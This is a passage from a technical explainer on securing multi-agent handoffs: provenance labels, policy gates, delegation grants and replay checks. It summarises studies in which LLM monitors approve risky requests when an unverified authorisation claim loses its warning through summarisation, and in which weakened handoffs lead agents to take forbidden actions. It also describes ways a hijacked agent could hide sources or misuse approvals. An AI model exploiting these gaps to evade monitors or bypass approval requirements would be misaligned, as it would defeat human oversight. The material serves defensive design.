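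The same method could give each item in the supplier quote its own label. The research agent would attach the quoted text "48,200" and the email's digest to the price, and the gate would search the email for that text. If the gate found it, the price would get the email's label. A project code quoted from the finance record would get only the finance record's label. The gate would need access to the source text, not just its digest, and a fixed rule for converting "48,200" to the number 48200.

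A successful search shows that the words occur in the source, but the agent may still have misunderstood them. The requests in Chen and colleagues' experiments included a withdrawn draft that looked like a rule, and a quote from that draft would pass the search. So would the quote "offer 48,200" if the email said "We can no longer offer 48,200". The model can also pair a correct quote with a wrong rule. When the researchers replaced the lists written by Qwen3-8B with correct ones, no decision that broke a requirement got through, so the remaining errors came from the extraction.

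Quotes don't solve the problem of the three past prices either. All three are in the finance record, so code can find whichever one the email led the agent to choose. An operator can safely use a quote to establish where a value came from, but the choice of that value still carries the labels of everything the model read. If the choice matters, code should make it, for example by always taking the price with the latest date.

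### Estimating which sources had an influence

NeuroTaint tries to measure influence instead. It runs after the agent has finished and works backwards from each sensitive action to the untrusted sources that might have affected it. Cai and colleagues begin with the cheapest evidence and move on only if it finds nothing:

1. They add a unique random marker to the source and look for it in the action's arguments.
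2. They measure how much text the source and the arguments share, with a threshold of 0.15.
3. They convert both texts into vectors that represent their meaning, and compare the vectors. The usual threshold is 0.60.
4. They divide a long source into short passages and compare each one separately.
5. They replace the source with neutral text and ask a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action.

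The last step is meant to catch cases like the three prices, where a source affects a choice but none of its words appear in the result. On the 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 influences and raised 16 false alarms. Most of its misses involved text that had changed through repeated paraphrasing or storage in memory.

These figures need some caution because Cai and colleagues built both the system and the benchmark. They also labelled each scenario by what was supposed to happen, which may differ from what the agent did in a given run. On two older benchmarks of unsafe actions, NeuroTaint did about as well as the FIDES baseline.

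A more basic problem with using the method as a gate is that its results may vary between runs. Fixing the software, the vector model and the thresholds would make the text comparisons exactly repeatable, but the last step asks a language model for a judgement. Cai and colleagues ran every scenario five times and took a majority vote. Even if the results were perfectly repeatable, an attacker could look for wording that scores just below a threshold. PACE avoids the model judge by searching for protected values in a fixed set of encodings, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that this search misses paraphrases, translations and fragments.

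Estimates are still useful if they can only make the labels stricter. An auditor can use them to find an input that the list omitted, or to decide which old handoffs to review more closely. An operator who uses an estimate to remove a label loses the guarantee that justified the broad input list.

### Who wrote the label

If the research agent's model writes its own input list, a hijacked model can omit the email and the algorithm won't detect the omission. The gate therefore has to check who wrote each record as well as what it contains.

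Ghosh addresses a similar problem in PCM by dividing tool results into two tiers. A T1 result is the agent's own report of what a tool returned. A T2 result comes from a separate gateway or executor that ran the tool for the agent. The signing service assigns the tier based on which program authenticated itself, so an agent can't turn its own report into a T2 result by writing "T2" in it. The service also records human approvals, as well as network activity that independent observers report.

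PCM then gives each claim one of three results. A claim is proven if the evidence passes verification and a record made by someone other than the agent establishes the claim. It is unproven if, for instance, its only support is the agent's own report. It fails if the evidence is invalid or contradicts it, or if the claim is malformed. A malformed claim fails even without evidence, so a sender can't get it marked unproven by withholding the records.

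Checking who wrote a record is not enough if the agent can choose what the record appears to mean. In PCM, agents name their own tool calls. An agent could give the name "refund-81-approved" to a call that only reads a file, ask a person to approve it, and later present the approval as permission for a refund. An early draft of the protocol accepted this. Ghosh now requires three linked records: the approval, the request that the person answered, and the decision that identifies the actual tool. A further check compares what the person approved with the action requested in the message, so approval of a $5 refund cannot be used for a $50 refund.

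Source labels need the same separation. The mail connector that fetched the supplier's email should write the email's source record, because the connector has the data on where the email came from and the model can't alter the record. A "verified" status should likewise be based on a record from whoever did the checking.

PCM alone cannot show that the input list is complete, because the agent chooses which records to show. Ghosh states that the protocol cannot prove that something did not happen. The research agent could therefore prove that it read the finance record without disclosing that it also read the email. To prevent this, the program that assembles the model's context should sign one record for each model call, covering everything in the context. The agent must then present the whole list or nothing. When the sender belongs to another organisation, the receiver has to decide whether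 to trust that organisation's program to keep a complete and accurate list.

### Unverified claims that become facts

Writing "unverified" beside a claim relies on the models to pass the warning along. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested what happens when the warning disappears. He wrote 40 requests that were acceptable only with proper authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard, and 16 harmless ones. Eleven language models, acting as monitors, approved or refused each request.

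Each monitor saw every request in four forms: with no claim of authorisation, with a claim marked as unverified, with an unmarked claim, and with a claim marked as verified. The table shows how often five of the monitors approved the 40 risky requests.

| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare statement | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
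| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |

For the first four monitors, removing the warning had a large effect, and a bare statement worked almost as well as a verified one. Qwen2.5-3B approved nearly everything that mentioned authorisation, even with the warning in place, which shows that a label gives no protection if it doesn't affect the decision.

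The bare statement also omitted the words attributing the claim to a planning agent, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the word "unverified". A separate test helps to distinguish their effects. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the risky requests when Hu marked the claim only as "requester-reported", and 16% when it was marked "unverified". This supports keeping origin and verification status as separate fields.

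Ordinary processing often removes the warning that a claim is unverified. In a sample of 60 summaries, 10–13% presented the unverified claim as a fact, and most of those came from the smallest model. Among 250 notes that models had compressed for storage in memory, the share ranged from 36% to 90% depending on the model. Two stronger language models made these assessments, which were not checked against human labels.

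Hu then connected a summariser, a memory compressor and a monitor. With the warning intact, the three monitors approved at most 5% of the risky requests, but they approved between 57% and 81% after the text had passed through the chain. They also refused between 47% and 100% of the harmless requests when the warning was intact, and none after the chain. The warning had made the monitors more cautious about everything, without helping them to tell a risky request from a harmless one.

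A more faithful summariser helped only a little. It kept the words indicating the claim's status in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but the two monitors in that test still approved 43% and 48% of the risky requests. The summaries often stated the authorisation in the main clause and left the caveat until the end. Telling monitors to accept only verified authorisation solved the problem for two Qwen models, made it worse for a smaller one, and caused Llama-3.1-8B to refuse many legitimate requests.

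Even a structured field can disappear if a model has to copy it. When Hu put the status in a JSON field and passed it through a summariser, Qwen2.5-7B preserved it in 85–88% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in only 10%. With ordinary prose, Llama preserved the status every time and Qwen in 20–25% of cases. This is a strong reason to keep labels in the envelope, where code rather than a model copies them. Hu recommends such a separate record but did not build or test one.

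### Approval requirements that become advice

A handoff can also weaken an instruction to stop, even when the relevant facts remain in the text. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that must complete a security review before sending a document to a vendor. A reviewing agent notices that the approval is missing. The handoff mentions this but describes it as a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document.

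The researchers studied 1,296 such cases with six model configurations. In every case, a reviewer with the full context had correctly identified the blocker, the unresolved condition that forbids an action. A model then wrote a handoff under one of several kinds of pressure, and another model chose an action based on the handoff without seeing the full policy. The researchers counted a blocker as deactivated if the handoff omitted necessary information or presented it as optional.

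| Type of handoff | Blockers deactivated | Forbidden actions chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compression that keeps the structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Blocker fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Approval left to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated compression | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Repeated compression damaged the most handoffs, but leaving the approval to the next agent led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. The next model can still act safely on a badly damaged record if it happens to be cautious. The rates come from invented business tasks under deliberately difficult conditions, so they don't show how often blockers fail in normal use.

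Sun and colleagues represent a blocker with four fields: the instruction to stop, the unresolved condition, the person or role who can resolve it, and a safe alternative. They ran each of 64 damaged handoffs through two models. Without a repair, the models chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. Restoring all four fields reduced this to zero and raised the share of runs in which the models recognised the blocker from 6.2% to 99.2%.

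A prompt telling the models to check for visible authorisation also reduced forbidden actions to 1.6%. But 95.3% of the handoffs still contained a deactivated blocker, because the prompt changed only how the models responded. Another agent without that prompt could read the same handoff and take a forbidden action.

A gate can protect a blocker the same way it protects a source label. If the supplier quote needs a director's approval before payment, code should copy all four fields into every envelope that follows. The payment agent's gate would refuse any envelope that had lost them, and would lift the block only if it found the director's signed approval for that purchase. Summaries can also lose the restrictions on who may see a piece of information, and without those the gate can't decide whether the writing agent may receive the payload.

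## Checking that this recipient may use the payload

If the orchestrator copies the supplier quote to every agent, the auditing agent's copy passes the integrity and source checks. Its gate must then check whether the sender addressed the message to the auditing agent and whether the policy lets that agent use the content for its current purpose. A payload can pass one of these checks and fail the other. If the research agent addresses the quote to the auditing agent by mistake, the address matches, but the policy still bars the auditing agent from using this finance record. If a payment order meant for another agent reaches the writing agent, the policy may let the writing agent read the order, but it shouldn't act on it.

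### The address and the permission

The gate compares the recipient in the signed envelope with the name the operator gave the gate. Ghosh's verifier does this before it checks the record of accepted messages, so misdelivered messages never take up space in that record. When several organisations take part, two agents may share a name. In Ghosh's protocol, an agent's name is unique only within one signing service, so two services can each have an agent called "uid:990101". A policy should therefore identify an agent by its name together with the organisation or key that authenticates it.

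The gate looks up the receiving agent and its purpose in the policy, and refuses access unless a rule allows that combination. The operator, or the program that starts the task, has to set the purpose. If the gate took it from the receiving model, a hijacked model could give whichever purpose the policy allows.

Both lookups need an authenticated identity. A gate built into the writing agent's program already has one. But a relay that runs the same check must make the requesting agent prove its identity, for instance with a private key, because any agent can put "writing agent" in a request.

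### How a policy engine decides

With three agents, a small table of permissions is enough. Larger systems often use a policy engine, a program that evaluates written rules. Cedar, developed at Amazon, is one language for writing such rules. According to *AutoCedar* (2026), each Cedar rule has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope and optional conditions. The scope limits which principals (who is asking), actions and resources the rule applies to. Cedar's documentation treats a user or device as a principal only after authentication.

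Two rules for the supplier quote could look like this:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"writing", action == Action::"use", resource)
when { context.purpose == "purchase proposal" };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"use", resource)
unless { resource.recipients.contains(principal) };
```

The permit rule lets the writing agent use payloads for purchase proposals. The forbid rule blocks any agent that is not on the payload's list of recipients. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does.

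No step calls a model. According to the language's design paper, *Cedar* (2024), evaluation is guaranteed to finish and to give the same decision for the same request, rules and hierarchy. The hierarchy records which agents belong to which groups. An operator who wants to repeat a decision later has to keep a copy of it along with the rules. The order of the rules doesn't matter, because evaluating one has no side effects. Agent platforms already use the language. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that rules in its AgentCore service can refer to the parameters of a tool call and to the caller's OAuth token, a credential issued by a login service.

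A gate meant to fail closed can fail open because of how Cedar handles errors. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the engine ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation. If a payload's recipient list is in a field misspelled "recipents", the forbid rule above causes an error, so only the permit rule applies, and it allows the writing agent's request without checking the list. Moving the list check into the permit rule avoids this, because an error there leaves no rule to permit the request.

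Cedar also has a validator that checks the rules against a schema of the expected fields. Rules that pass cause no such errors if each request also fits the schema. Cedar returns the identifiers of any rules that caused errors with every decision, so the gate can refuse whenever there is an error. It also returns the rules that determined the outcome, which the gate can record as its reasons.

Open Policy Agent, another widely used engine, evaluates rules written in Rego against JSON data. It needs more care in a gate because Rego has built-in functions that read the clock and fetch web pages. The operator should supply the time and any web content as recorded inputs instead. A Rego rule that doesn't match gives no result, rather than "false", so the policy should refuse by default.

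### Payloads with several sources

The forbid rule needs a list of recipients for the whole payload, but the restrictions belong to its sources. The gate can compute the list from the source labels. An agent may use the payload only if every source permits it, so the permitted recipients are the intersection of the sources' lists:

`recipients(payload) = recipients(source 1) ∩ … ∩ recipients(source n)`

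The supplier's email may go to the writing and auditing agents, and the finance record only to the writing agent:

`{writing, auditing} ∩ {writing} = {writing}`

The writing agent's gate accepts the quote, and the auditing agent's gate refuses it. Taking the union of the recipient lists would have released the finance record to agents that only the email's broader list allows. Adding a source can reduce the number of allowed recipients or the payload's trust level, but it can never increase either.

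If the sources also restrict purposes, the gate has to intersect the pairs of recipient and purpose that each source permits. Suppose one source permits the writing agent to draft and the auditing agent to review, while another permits the writing agent to review and the auditing agent to draft. The sources have no pair in common, so no agent may use the combined payload. A gate that intersected agents and purposes separately would wrongly allow all four pairs, because both sources list the same two agents and the same two purposes.

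A missing list has to count as an empty one. Otherwise anyone who deleted the restriction would open the payload to everybody.

If agents apply the rule strictly, they soon produce payloads that nobody may receive. The writing agent's purchase proposal draws on the quote, which draws on the finance record, so only the writing agent may receive the proposal, and the director who has to approve it can't see it. Someone with authority over the finance record therefore has to release the proposal by signing a separate record that contains the proposal's digest and the new recipients. The release applies only to that digest, so the writing agent can't reuse it for a different document. If the auditing agent needs only the supplier's email, the research agent can send a separate payload based on the email alone, as long as it writes that payload in a context that never contained the finance record.

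### Where to put the check

A gate at the receiving end can stop the auditing agent's model from reading the quote, but the bytes are already on the auditing agent's machine. They may be in a log, a crash report or a backup, and whoever runs the machine can read them. The gate should delete a refused payload and log only its digest and the reason for refusal. This limits the exposure but doesn't undo it, so the operator has to act before the payload reaches that machine to prevent disclosure.

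| Method | Who can read a payload sent to the wrong agent | What the operator relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Check by the sender | Nobody new, if the check works | The sender's code and its copy of the recipient rules |
| Check by a relay | The relay | The relay's honesty and its way of authenticating agents |
| Encryption to the recipient's key | Only the holder of the matching private key | The correct public key and a safely stored private key |
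| Check by the recipient's gate | Anyone with access to the recipient's machine | The recipient's gate and what it does with refused payloads |

Checking at the sender takes the least work to prevent disclosure, but the check has to run in code outside the model. Ghosh's signing service, as designed, would not make this check, because it signs messages and leaves the receiver to check whether their requests are permitted. The sender may also lack the receiving organisation's current rules. A relay can apply one set of rules to all traffic using only the envelope, but if it also carries the payload unencrypted, the payload can leak there too.

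The sender can encrypt the payload with a fresh random key, then encrypt that key with the recipient's public key, so that relays and unintended recipients can't read the payload. Ghosh describes Notarized Agents, a system in which the service an agent calls writes a receipt of the action, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a log. Ghosh's own protocol relies on TLS for confidentiality instead of encrypting the messages themselves, so relays can still read them.

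An encrypted payload still needs a permission check. The sender can encrypt it to the wrong agent, the right agent can pass on the decrypted text, and a key doesn't restrict what its holder uses the content for.

Even when the payload is encrypted, the digest in the envelope can reveal it. The supplier quote contains only a currency and an amount. Anyone who knows the format could hash every whole amount up to a million within seconds and find the one that matches the digest. Ghosh avoids this problem for recorded tool calls by computing an HMAC with a random 32-byte value, which the signing service gives only to the session that made the call. For the quote, the sender could add a random value to the payload before hashing and encrypting it.

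### Narrowing at each further handoff

Once the writing agent has legitimately read the quote, it may pass the content on. Each handoff may keep or tighten the restrictions but never loosen them. The gate already enforces this for recipients if it takes the intersection of the allowed recipients at every step. For other conditions, such as a spending limit, the gate needs a way to tell whether one condition is at least as strict as another.

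Ghosh solves this for grants, signed records that let an agent make a certain kind of request. In his example, a person called Alice approves refunds of up to $200 for order 81. An agent that holds this grant may pass a narrower version to another agent if Alice allowed delegation. Each condition in a grant takes one of four forms: equal to a value, in a list, at most a number, or at least a number. A fixed table determines which conditions in the new grant satisfy each condition in the old one:

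| Condition in the old grant | Conditions that satisfy it in the new grant |
|---|---|
| Equal to x | Equal to x, or in a list that contains only x |
| In list S | Equal to a text value in S, or in a list drawn entirely from S |
| At most b | Equal to a number no greater than b, or at most a number no greater than b |
| At least b | Equal to a number no less than b, or at least a number no less than b |

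Every condition in the old grant must have a matching condition on the same field in the new one. If the old grant allows more than $100 on order 81, a new grant for up to $100 on that order passes. The new grant fails if it leaves out the order number, because dropping a condition widens the grant even though the amount is smaller. The types must match too, since some programming languages treat "true" and the number 1 as equal.

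In every combination the table allows, any value that satisfies the new condition also satisfies the old one. Therefore, if the last grant in a chain permits a request, all the earlier grants also permit it, including the one a person approved.

Checking a grant against the table sometimes rejects one that is in fact narrow enough. "At least 81 and at most 81" means the same as "equal to 81", but the two don't match under the table's rules, which compare conditions one at a time. A solver could detect the equivalence. *How We Built Cedar* describes a compiler that translates Cedar rules into logical formulas for such solvers. Ghosh chose the table because it is easy to implement the same way in independent programs, and an honest agent can avoid the problem by repeating the original condition.

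The receiving verifier rechecks the whole chain. Each grant contains the digest of the one before it, and its issuer must be the agent that received the earlier grant. Every grant in the chain must permit the request, much as every grant must permit the recipient. In Ghosh's tests, the verifier rejected all 90 messages that claimed false authority and all 11 grants that Ghosh had signed with the genuine key to imitate a faulty signing service.

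These grants limit what an agent may request, not who may read a payload, but the table also works for a recipient field. If the quote's envelope allows the writing and auditing agents, a later envelope may remove the auditing agent but may not add the payment agent.

### HDP's record of handoffs

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which records how a task passed from a person to a series of agents. A token sent with the task identifies the person and states what they authorised, including the tools, the sensitivity of the data, whether agents may use the network and, optionally, the maximum number of handoffs. The issuer signs this part at the start, so any later change to it invalidates the signature.

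Each agent then adds a hop, an entry with its identifier, the time and a summary of what it is about to do. The signature on a new hop covers:

`[first signature, hop 1, …, hop n − 1, new hop]`

The earlier hops include their own signatures, and the new hop doesn't yet have one. If someone later edits hop 2, its signature and those of all later hops fail verification. A verifier needs only the issuer's public key, the current session identifier and the time. Dalugoda estimates that checking ten hops takes less than two milliseconds.

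The chain is easier to tamper with at its end, because removing the last hop leaves all the remaining signatures valid. An agent can also forward the token unchanged, without adding itself to the chain. The limit on handoffs therefore applies only to those that agents record.

HDP's scope is fixed for the life of the token. An agent can't widen it, and can't narrow it for the next agent because a hop has no field for tighter limits. Widening the scope requires a new token from a person, linked to the old one. Dalugoda states that the protocol records what a person authorised but does not enforce it, so a separate policy check has to compare the action with the scope.

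Dalugoda's *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (2026), last updated on 6 October, is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal that has not become a standard. In version 0.1 of the protocol, the issuer signs every hop with its key. A valid signature shows that the issuer recorded the hop, but not that the named agent wrote it. The tokens aren't encrypted, so every recipient can see who authorised the task. Removing that name for privacy invalidates the first signature.

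An operator could use HDP to find out afterwards which agents handled the quote, but would still need the intersection rule to keep it from the auditing agent.

### What summaries do to restrictions

All of these checks need restrictions that code can read. In many systems, the restriction is only a sentence in the text, such as "for the scheduler only", which a model may keep or drop when it summarises the text. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to such sentences. They wrote 36 scenarios in seven areas, including human resources, medical administration and scheduling. Each contained facts that the next agent needed, sensitive facts that it didn't need, and restrictions on using those facts. In one, a person has an appointment with an immigration lawyer, and the next agent needs to know only that the person is unavailable.

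Language models turned each scenario into a handoff. Another model then scored how well each handoff preserved the restrictions and the necessary facts, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully preserved). Its scores agreed with human labels on 92% of 100 sampled items. The table compares handoffs in five ordinary formats with handoffs limited to 25 words.

| Model | Restrictions, ordinary formats | Restrictions, 25 words | Facts, ordinary formats | Facts, 25 words |
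|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.954 | 0.690 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.880 | 0.580 | 0.980 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.915 | 0.557 | 0.986 | 0.977 |

The short handoffs kept almost all the facts but left out 25% to 39% of the restrictions entirely. Limits on the audience were kept better than most other restrictions. For GPT-5-mini, they scored 0.806, compared with 0.285 for statements that someone had shared a fact in private. Changing the heading above the restrictions from "context" to "instructions" made no reliable difference.

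The original texts averaged only 29 words, so the ordinary handoffs were often longer than the texts they summarised. The high scores in the ordinary formats are therefore a poor guide to real summaries of long conversations. Wang and colleagues also tried 493 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a dataset written by other researchers. In short handoffs, restrictions scored 0.28 and facts 0.95. These scenarios were also partly artificial, but the results suggest that the main test didn't exaggerate the problem.

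### How the wording affects leaks

Even if a restriction survives the handoff, it still has to affect what the next agent does. In a further test, Wang and colleagues gave the models handoffs that contained a sensitive fact and varied only the wording of the restriction. They used 12 scenarios with four prompts each, for 48 outputs per wording. The table shows how many outputs revealed the fact to the wrong audience, based on a search for known phrases.

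| Restriction in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| States that the fact is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Orders the agent not to disclose the fact | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With the vague wording, information leaked in 73%, 50% and 38% of cases. Leaks dropped sharply with the next wording, which was still polite but mentioned disclosure. Counting paraphrases found by a language model raised GPT-5-mini's leaks from 2 to 8 for the statement of confidentiality, but left them at 2 for the order.

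Deleting forbidden phrases from the handoff kept those exact phrases out of all 288 outputs from each of the two main models, but two outside reviewers agreed that 10 of 130 sampled outputs still leaked. One output avoided the words "lost their job" but warned against sharing the person's "employment status".

### The allowlist and its errors

Finally, Wang and colleagues attached an allowlist to each fact, a field listing the audiences that could receive it. The lists for sensitive facts were empty. With correct lists, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B leaked in 0 of 48 outputs. The researchers then damaged the lists in several ways and ran the test again, this time including Qwen3-32B:

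| Allowlist | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Broadened or weakened | 10 | 4 | 15 |
| Field name misspelled | 23 | 18 | 14 |
| Field badly formatted | 40 | 22 | 33 |
| Meaning reversed | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| No restriction | 43 | 39 | 36 |

With the field's meaning reversed, GPT-5-mini leaked in 44 of 48 outputs, about as often as with no restriction, so the field's structure alone gave no protection.

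The models in this experiment read the lists and followed an instruction to mention a fact only to a listed audience. No code enforced the lists. A clearly worded sentence worked about as well, with 0, 1 and 1 leaks in the same test. The case for a typed field is therefore that a program can read it. A gate that fails closed would refuse a payload with a misspelled or badly formatted field, two errors that caused many leaks here. It would still accept a broadened or reversed list, because the list would be well-formed and the gate could not tell that the names were wrong.

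The correct lists came from the researchers' own annotations of the scenarios, and producing them automatically remains an open problem. When 5% of the audience labels were wrong, the two main models leaked in 2 and 3 of 48 outputs. When 30% were wrong, they leaked in 11 and 15, and they completed fewer tasks because some errors kept necessary facts from the next agent. Wang and colleagues recommend that a system produce no list when it can't extract one reliably. A gate that followed this recommendation would withhold the payload from everyone until someone supplied the list.

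An operator can avoid much of the extraction problem by taking the list from the system that holds the source. The finance system already controls who may open the record, so its connector can copy those permissions into the signed source record without using a model to infer them. The gate would still apply any mistaken permissions. If the finance system wrongly lists the auditing agent, the intersection becomes {writing, auditing}, and a copy of the quote addressed to the auditing agent passes. The same happens if the list was correct when the connector copied it but the auditing agent has since lost its access.

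## Checking expiry, repetition and staleness

The auditing agent's access is not the only thing that can change after the research agent signs the supplier quote. People call a payload "fresh" in three different senses, and a payload can pass two of the tests while failing the other:

- **It is within its validity period.** A quote that expires at 10:15 and first arrives at 10:20 is too late.
- **The gate has not accepted it before.** If the same quote arrives at 10:05 and again at 10:06, the gate should refuse the second copy.
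- **Its content is still true.** If the supplier raises the price at 10:03, a quote that first arrives at 10:05 is unexpired and new, but stale.

The gate can check expiry with a clock and repetition with its record of accepted messages. Staleness is harder to check because the envelope stays the same when the supplier raises the price.

### Expiry with a clock allowance

The research agent's signing service and the writing agent's gate run on different machines, and their clocks may disagree. The gate therefore adds an allowance, here 30 seconds, at both ends of the validity period:

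`issued − allowance ≤ now ≤ expires + allowance`

The gate uses its own clock for "now". The signing service issued the quote at 10:00:00 with an expiry of 10:15:00, so the gate accepts it from 09:59:30 to 10:15:30.

| Arrival on the gate's clock | Distance from the 10:15:30 limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:40 | 50 seconds before | Pass |
| 10:15:20 | 10 seconds before | Pass, because of the allowance |
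| 10:16:00 | 30 seconds after | Refuse: expired |

The allowance can let a message in later than the operator might expect. If the gate's clock runs 30 seconds behind the signing service's, the gate can accept the quote a full minute after it expires, because its clock reads 10:15:30 when the signing service's reads 10:16:00. For a payment order, where accepting late may do more harm than refusing, the operator can subtract the allowance from the expiry time instead of adding it.

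A receiver can set a tighter limit on future timestamps than on old ones. Delays make messages look old, but only a wrong clock or a false timestamp makes a message look as if it came from the future. In the email-like design of Qiu and colleagues, servers accept timestamps up to 300 seconds old but no more than 60 seconds ahead.

### Who sets the times, and what the gate records

The signing service should set both the issue time and the expiry, because a hijacked agent that chose its own expiry could make a message valid for years. The gate can refuse any envelope valid for longer than the receiver's policy allows. This guards against a misconfigured signing service, but not against someone who has stolen the signing key and can issue a new message whenever one expires.

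The gate must log the clock reading it used, or an auditor can't reproduce the verdict. When an auditor reruns the gate a month later, it accepts the quote that arrived at 10:15:20 only if it uses the recorded time and the same allowance.

### Choosing a lifetime

A payload's lifetime has to cover ordinary delivery delays, including retries. Qiu and colleagues measured the effect of outages by making a receiving server temporarily refuse connections. The sending server retried after 1 second, doubled the wait after each failure, and gave up when a message was about 290 seconds old. Every message arrived after outages of 30 and 240 seconds. After outages of 270 seconds, 54 or 55 messages in each run arrived and three or four expired.

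Those messages expired even though the outage was shorter than the 300-second window. A message sent at the start of the outage was last tried at about 127 and 255 seconds, and the next attempt would have come at 511 seconds. The lifetime therefore has to cover the longest expected outage plus the wait until the next retry.

Theft and changing content are reasons to keep the lifetime short. Dalugoda gives delegation tokens a default lifetime of 24 hours but recommends lifetimes of minutes where security matters more. His protocol also ties each token to one session, so a stolen token works only in that session until it expires.

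If a source has its own deadline, the payload shouldn't outlast it. When the supplier's offer ends at 10:10, code should set the quote's expiry to 10:10 at the latest. Ghosh applies the same principle to permissions, so a grant that one agent passes to another can't expire later than the original.

An agent that is often offline needs payloads with a longer lifetime, or has to request a new copy when it returns. Qiu and colleagues check the timestamp only when a message reaches the receiving server. In their tests, agents collected messages after about 360 and 600 seconds offline. A quote that reached the server at 10:05 may still be there at 10:20, so the agent's own gate must check the expiry again when the agent opens its inbox.

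### Expiry at signing time and at arrival

A verifier can compare an expiry time with the time of signing or the time of arrival. Ghosh uses the signing time for grants. Suppose Alice's permission for refunds ends at 11:00, and the signing service signs an agent's request at 10:59, but the request arrives at 11:03. The request passes because the permission was still valid at signing. An auditor who repeats this comparison years later gets the same answer, because both times are in the signed message. If the verifier used the arrival time, the request would fail, and the auditor would need the receiver's recorded clock reading to repeat the check.

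Because the check uses signing time, the request never becomes too old. Someone who captured it could present it a year later, and the grant would still pass. Ghosh therefore requires any receiver that acts on messages to also run a replay check, which refuses timestamps more than 300 seconds from the receiver's clock. A request signed just before 11:00 can still pass until almost 11:05.

A gate needs to compare the payload's own expiry with the arrival time. The signing service always signs the quote before it expires, so comparing the expiry with the signing time would pass every quote, however late it arrived. The gate can still reasonably use the signing time when checking the permission behind the message.

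### Why the gate remembers nonces

Checking a signature can't reveal a repeated message, because the second copy carries the same valid signature as the first. If the payload is a payment order, an agent that accepts both copies may pay the supplier twice. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026), which analyses an agent payment system, proves that a server without a record of earlier payments grants access every time someone resends a payment that is still valid.

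The gate avoids this by storing the nonce of each message it accepts and refusing any message whose nonce it already has. It must keep each nonce for as long as the message could still pass the expiry check. If the gate deleted the quote's nonce at 10:10, a copy arriving at 10:12 would look new. With the 30-second allowance, the gate must keep the nonce through 10:15:30, after which the expiry check refuses every copy.

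A message with a timestamp in the future stays acceptable for longer, so the receiver must also keep its nonce for longer. If a receiver accepts timestamps from 300 seconds ago to 60 seconds ahead, a message dated 60 seconds ahead remains acceptable for 360 seconds after it arrives. A receiver that deleted every nonce 300 seconds after arrival could accept a replay of that message during the last 60 seconds. It can prevent this by deleting each nonce 300 seconds after the message's timestamp instead.

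Most systems can easily spare the memory to store nonces. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) tested windows of 5 to 300 seconds at 10,000 transactions a second, and the stored nonces never took more than about 12 MB. But the test lasted only 10 seconds, so even the 300-second window held 10 seconds of traffic. If each entry takes the same space, 300 seconds of traffic at that rate would need about 360 MB.

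### PCM's replay algorithm

Ghosh designed the replay check in his PCM protocol to use a fixed amount of memory per sender and to survive a restart. The receiver keeps a list of nonces and timestamps for each sender, in order of arrival. It also keeps a floor time for each sender and refuses any message from that sender with a timestamp at or before it. The receiver also stores when it created the whole record.

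PCM identifies a sender by both its key and its agent name, so traffic from an agent with the same name at another signing service doesn't affect the sender's list or floor.

After verifying the signature and the recipient, the verifier runs these steps:

1. Refuse the message if its timestamp isn't a real time, for instance because it gives month 13.
2. Refuse it if the timestamp is more than 300 seconds from the receiver's clock, or earlier than the creation of the record.
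3. Refuse it if the timestamp is at or before the sender's floor.
4. Refuse it if the nonce is already in the sender's list.
5. Otherwise, add the nonce and timestamp to the end of the list.
6. Remove entries from the front of the list as long as their timestamps are more than 300 seconds old.
7. If more than 4,096 entries remain, remove the first one and raise the floor to its timestamp, unless the floor is already higher. Repeat until 4,096 remain.

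The 300-second window lets the receiver safely delete old nonces, because step 2 rejects any message old enough for step 6 to have deleted its nonce.

The floor lets the receiver reject copies even when a sender's messages fill the list within those 300 seconds. Suppose the list could hold only three entries, and messages signed at 10:00:01, 10:00:02, 10:00:03 and 10:00:04 arrive in that order. To fit the fourth, the receiver removes the first entry and raises the floor to 10:00:01. The first message's nonce is no longer in the list, but the receiver still rejects a copy at step 3 because its timestamp is not later than the floor.

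Legitimate messages can also fall below the floor. If a message signed at 10:00:00 arrives after the other four, the receiver refuses it despite never having accepted it before. With the real limit of 4,096 entries, this can happen when a sender averages more than about 14 messages a second. At 100 messages a second, the list covers only the last 41 seconds, so the receiver refuses a message that takes a minute to arrive, even though the window is five minutes long.

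When the record is full, Qiu and colleagues' server instead returns a temporary error, and the sending server tries again later. This avoids permanently refusing a delayed message just because later ones arrived first, but new messages have to wait until the record has room.

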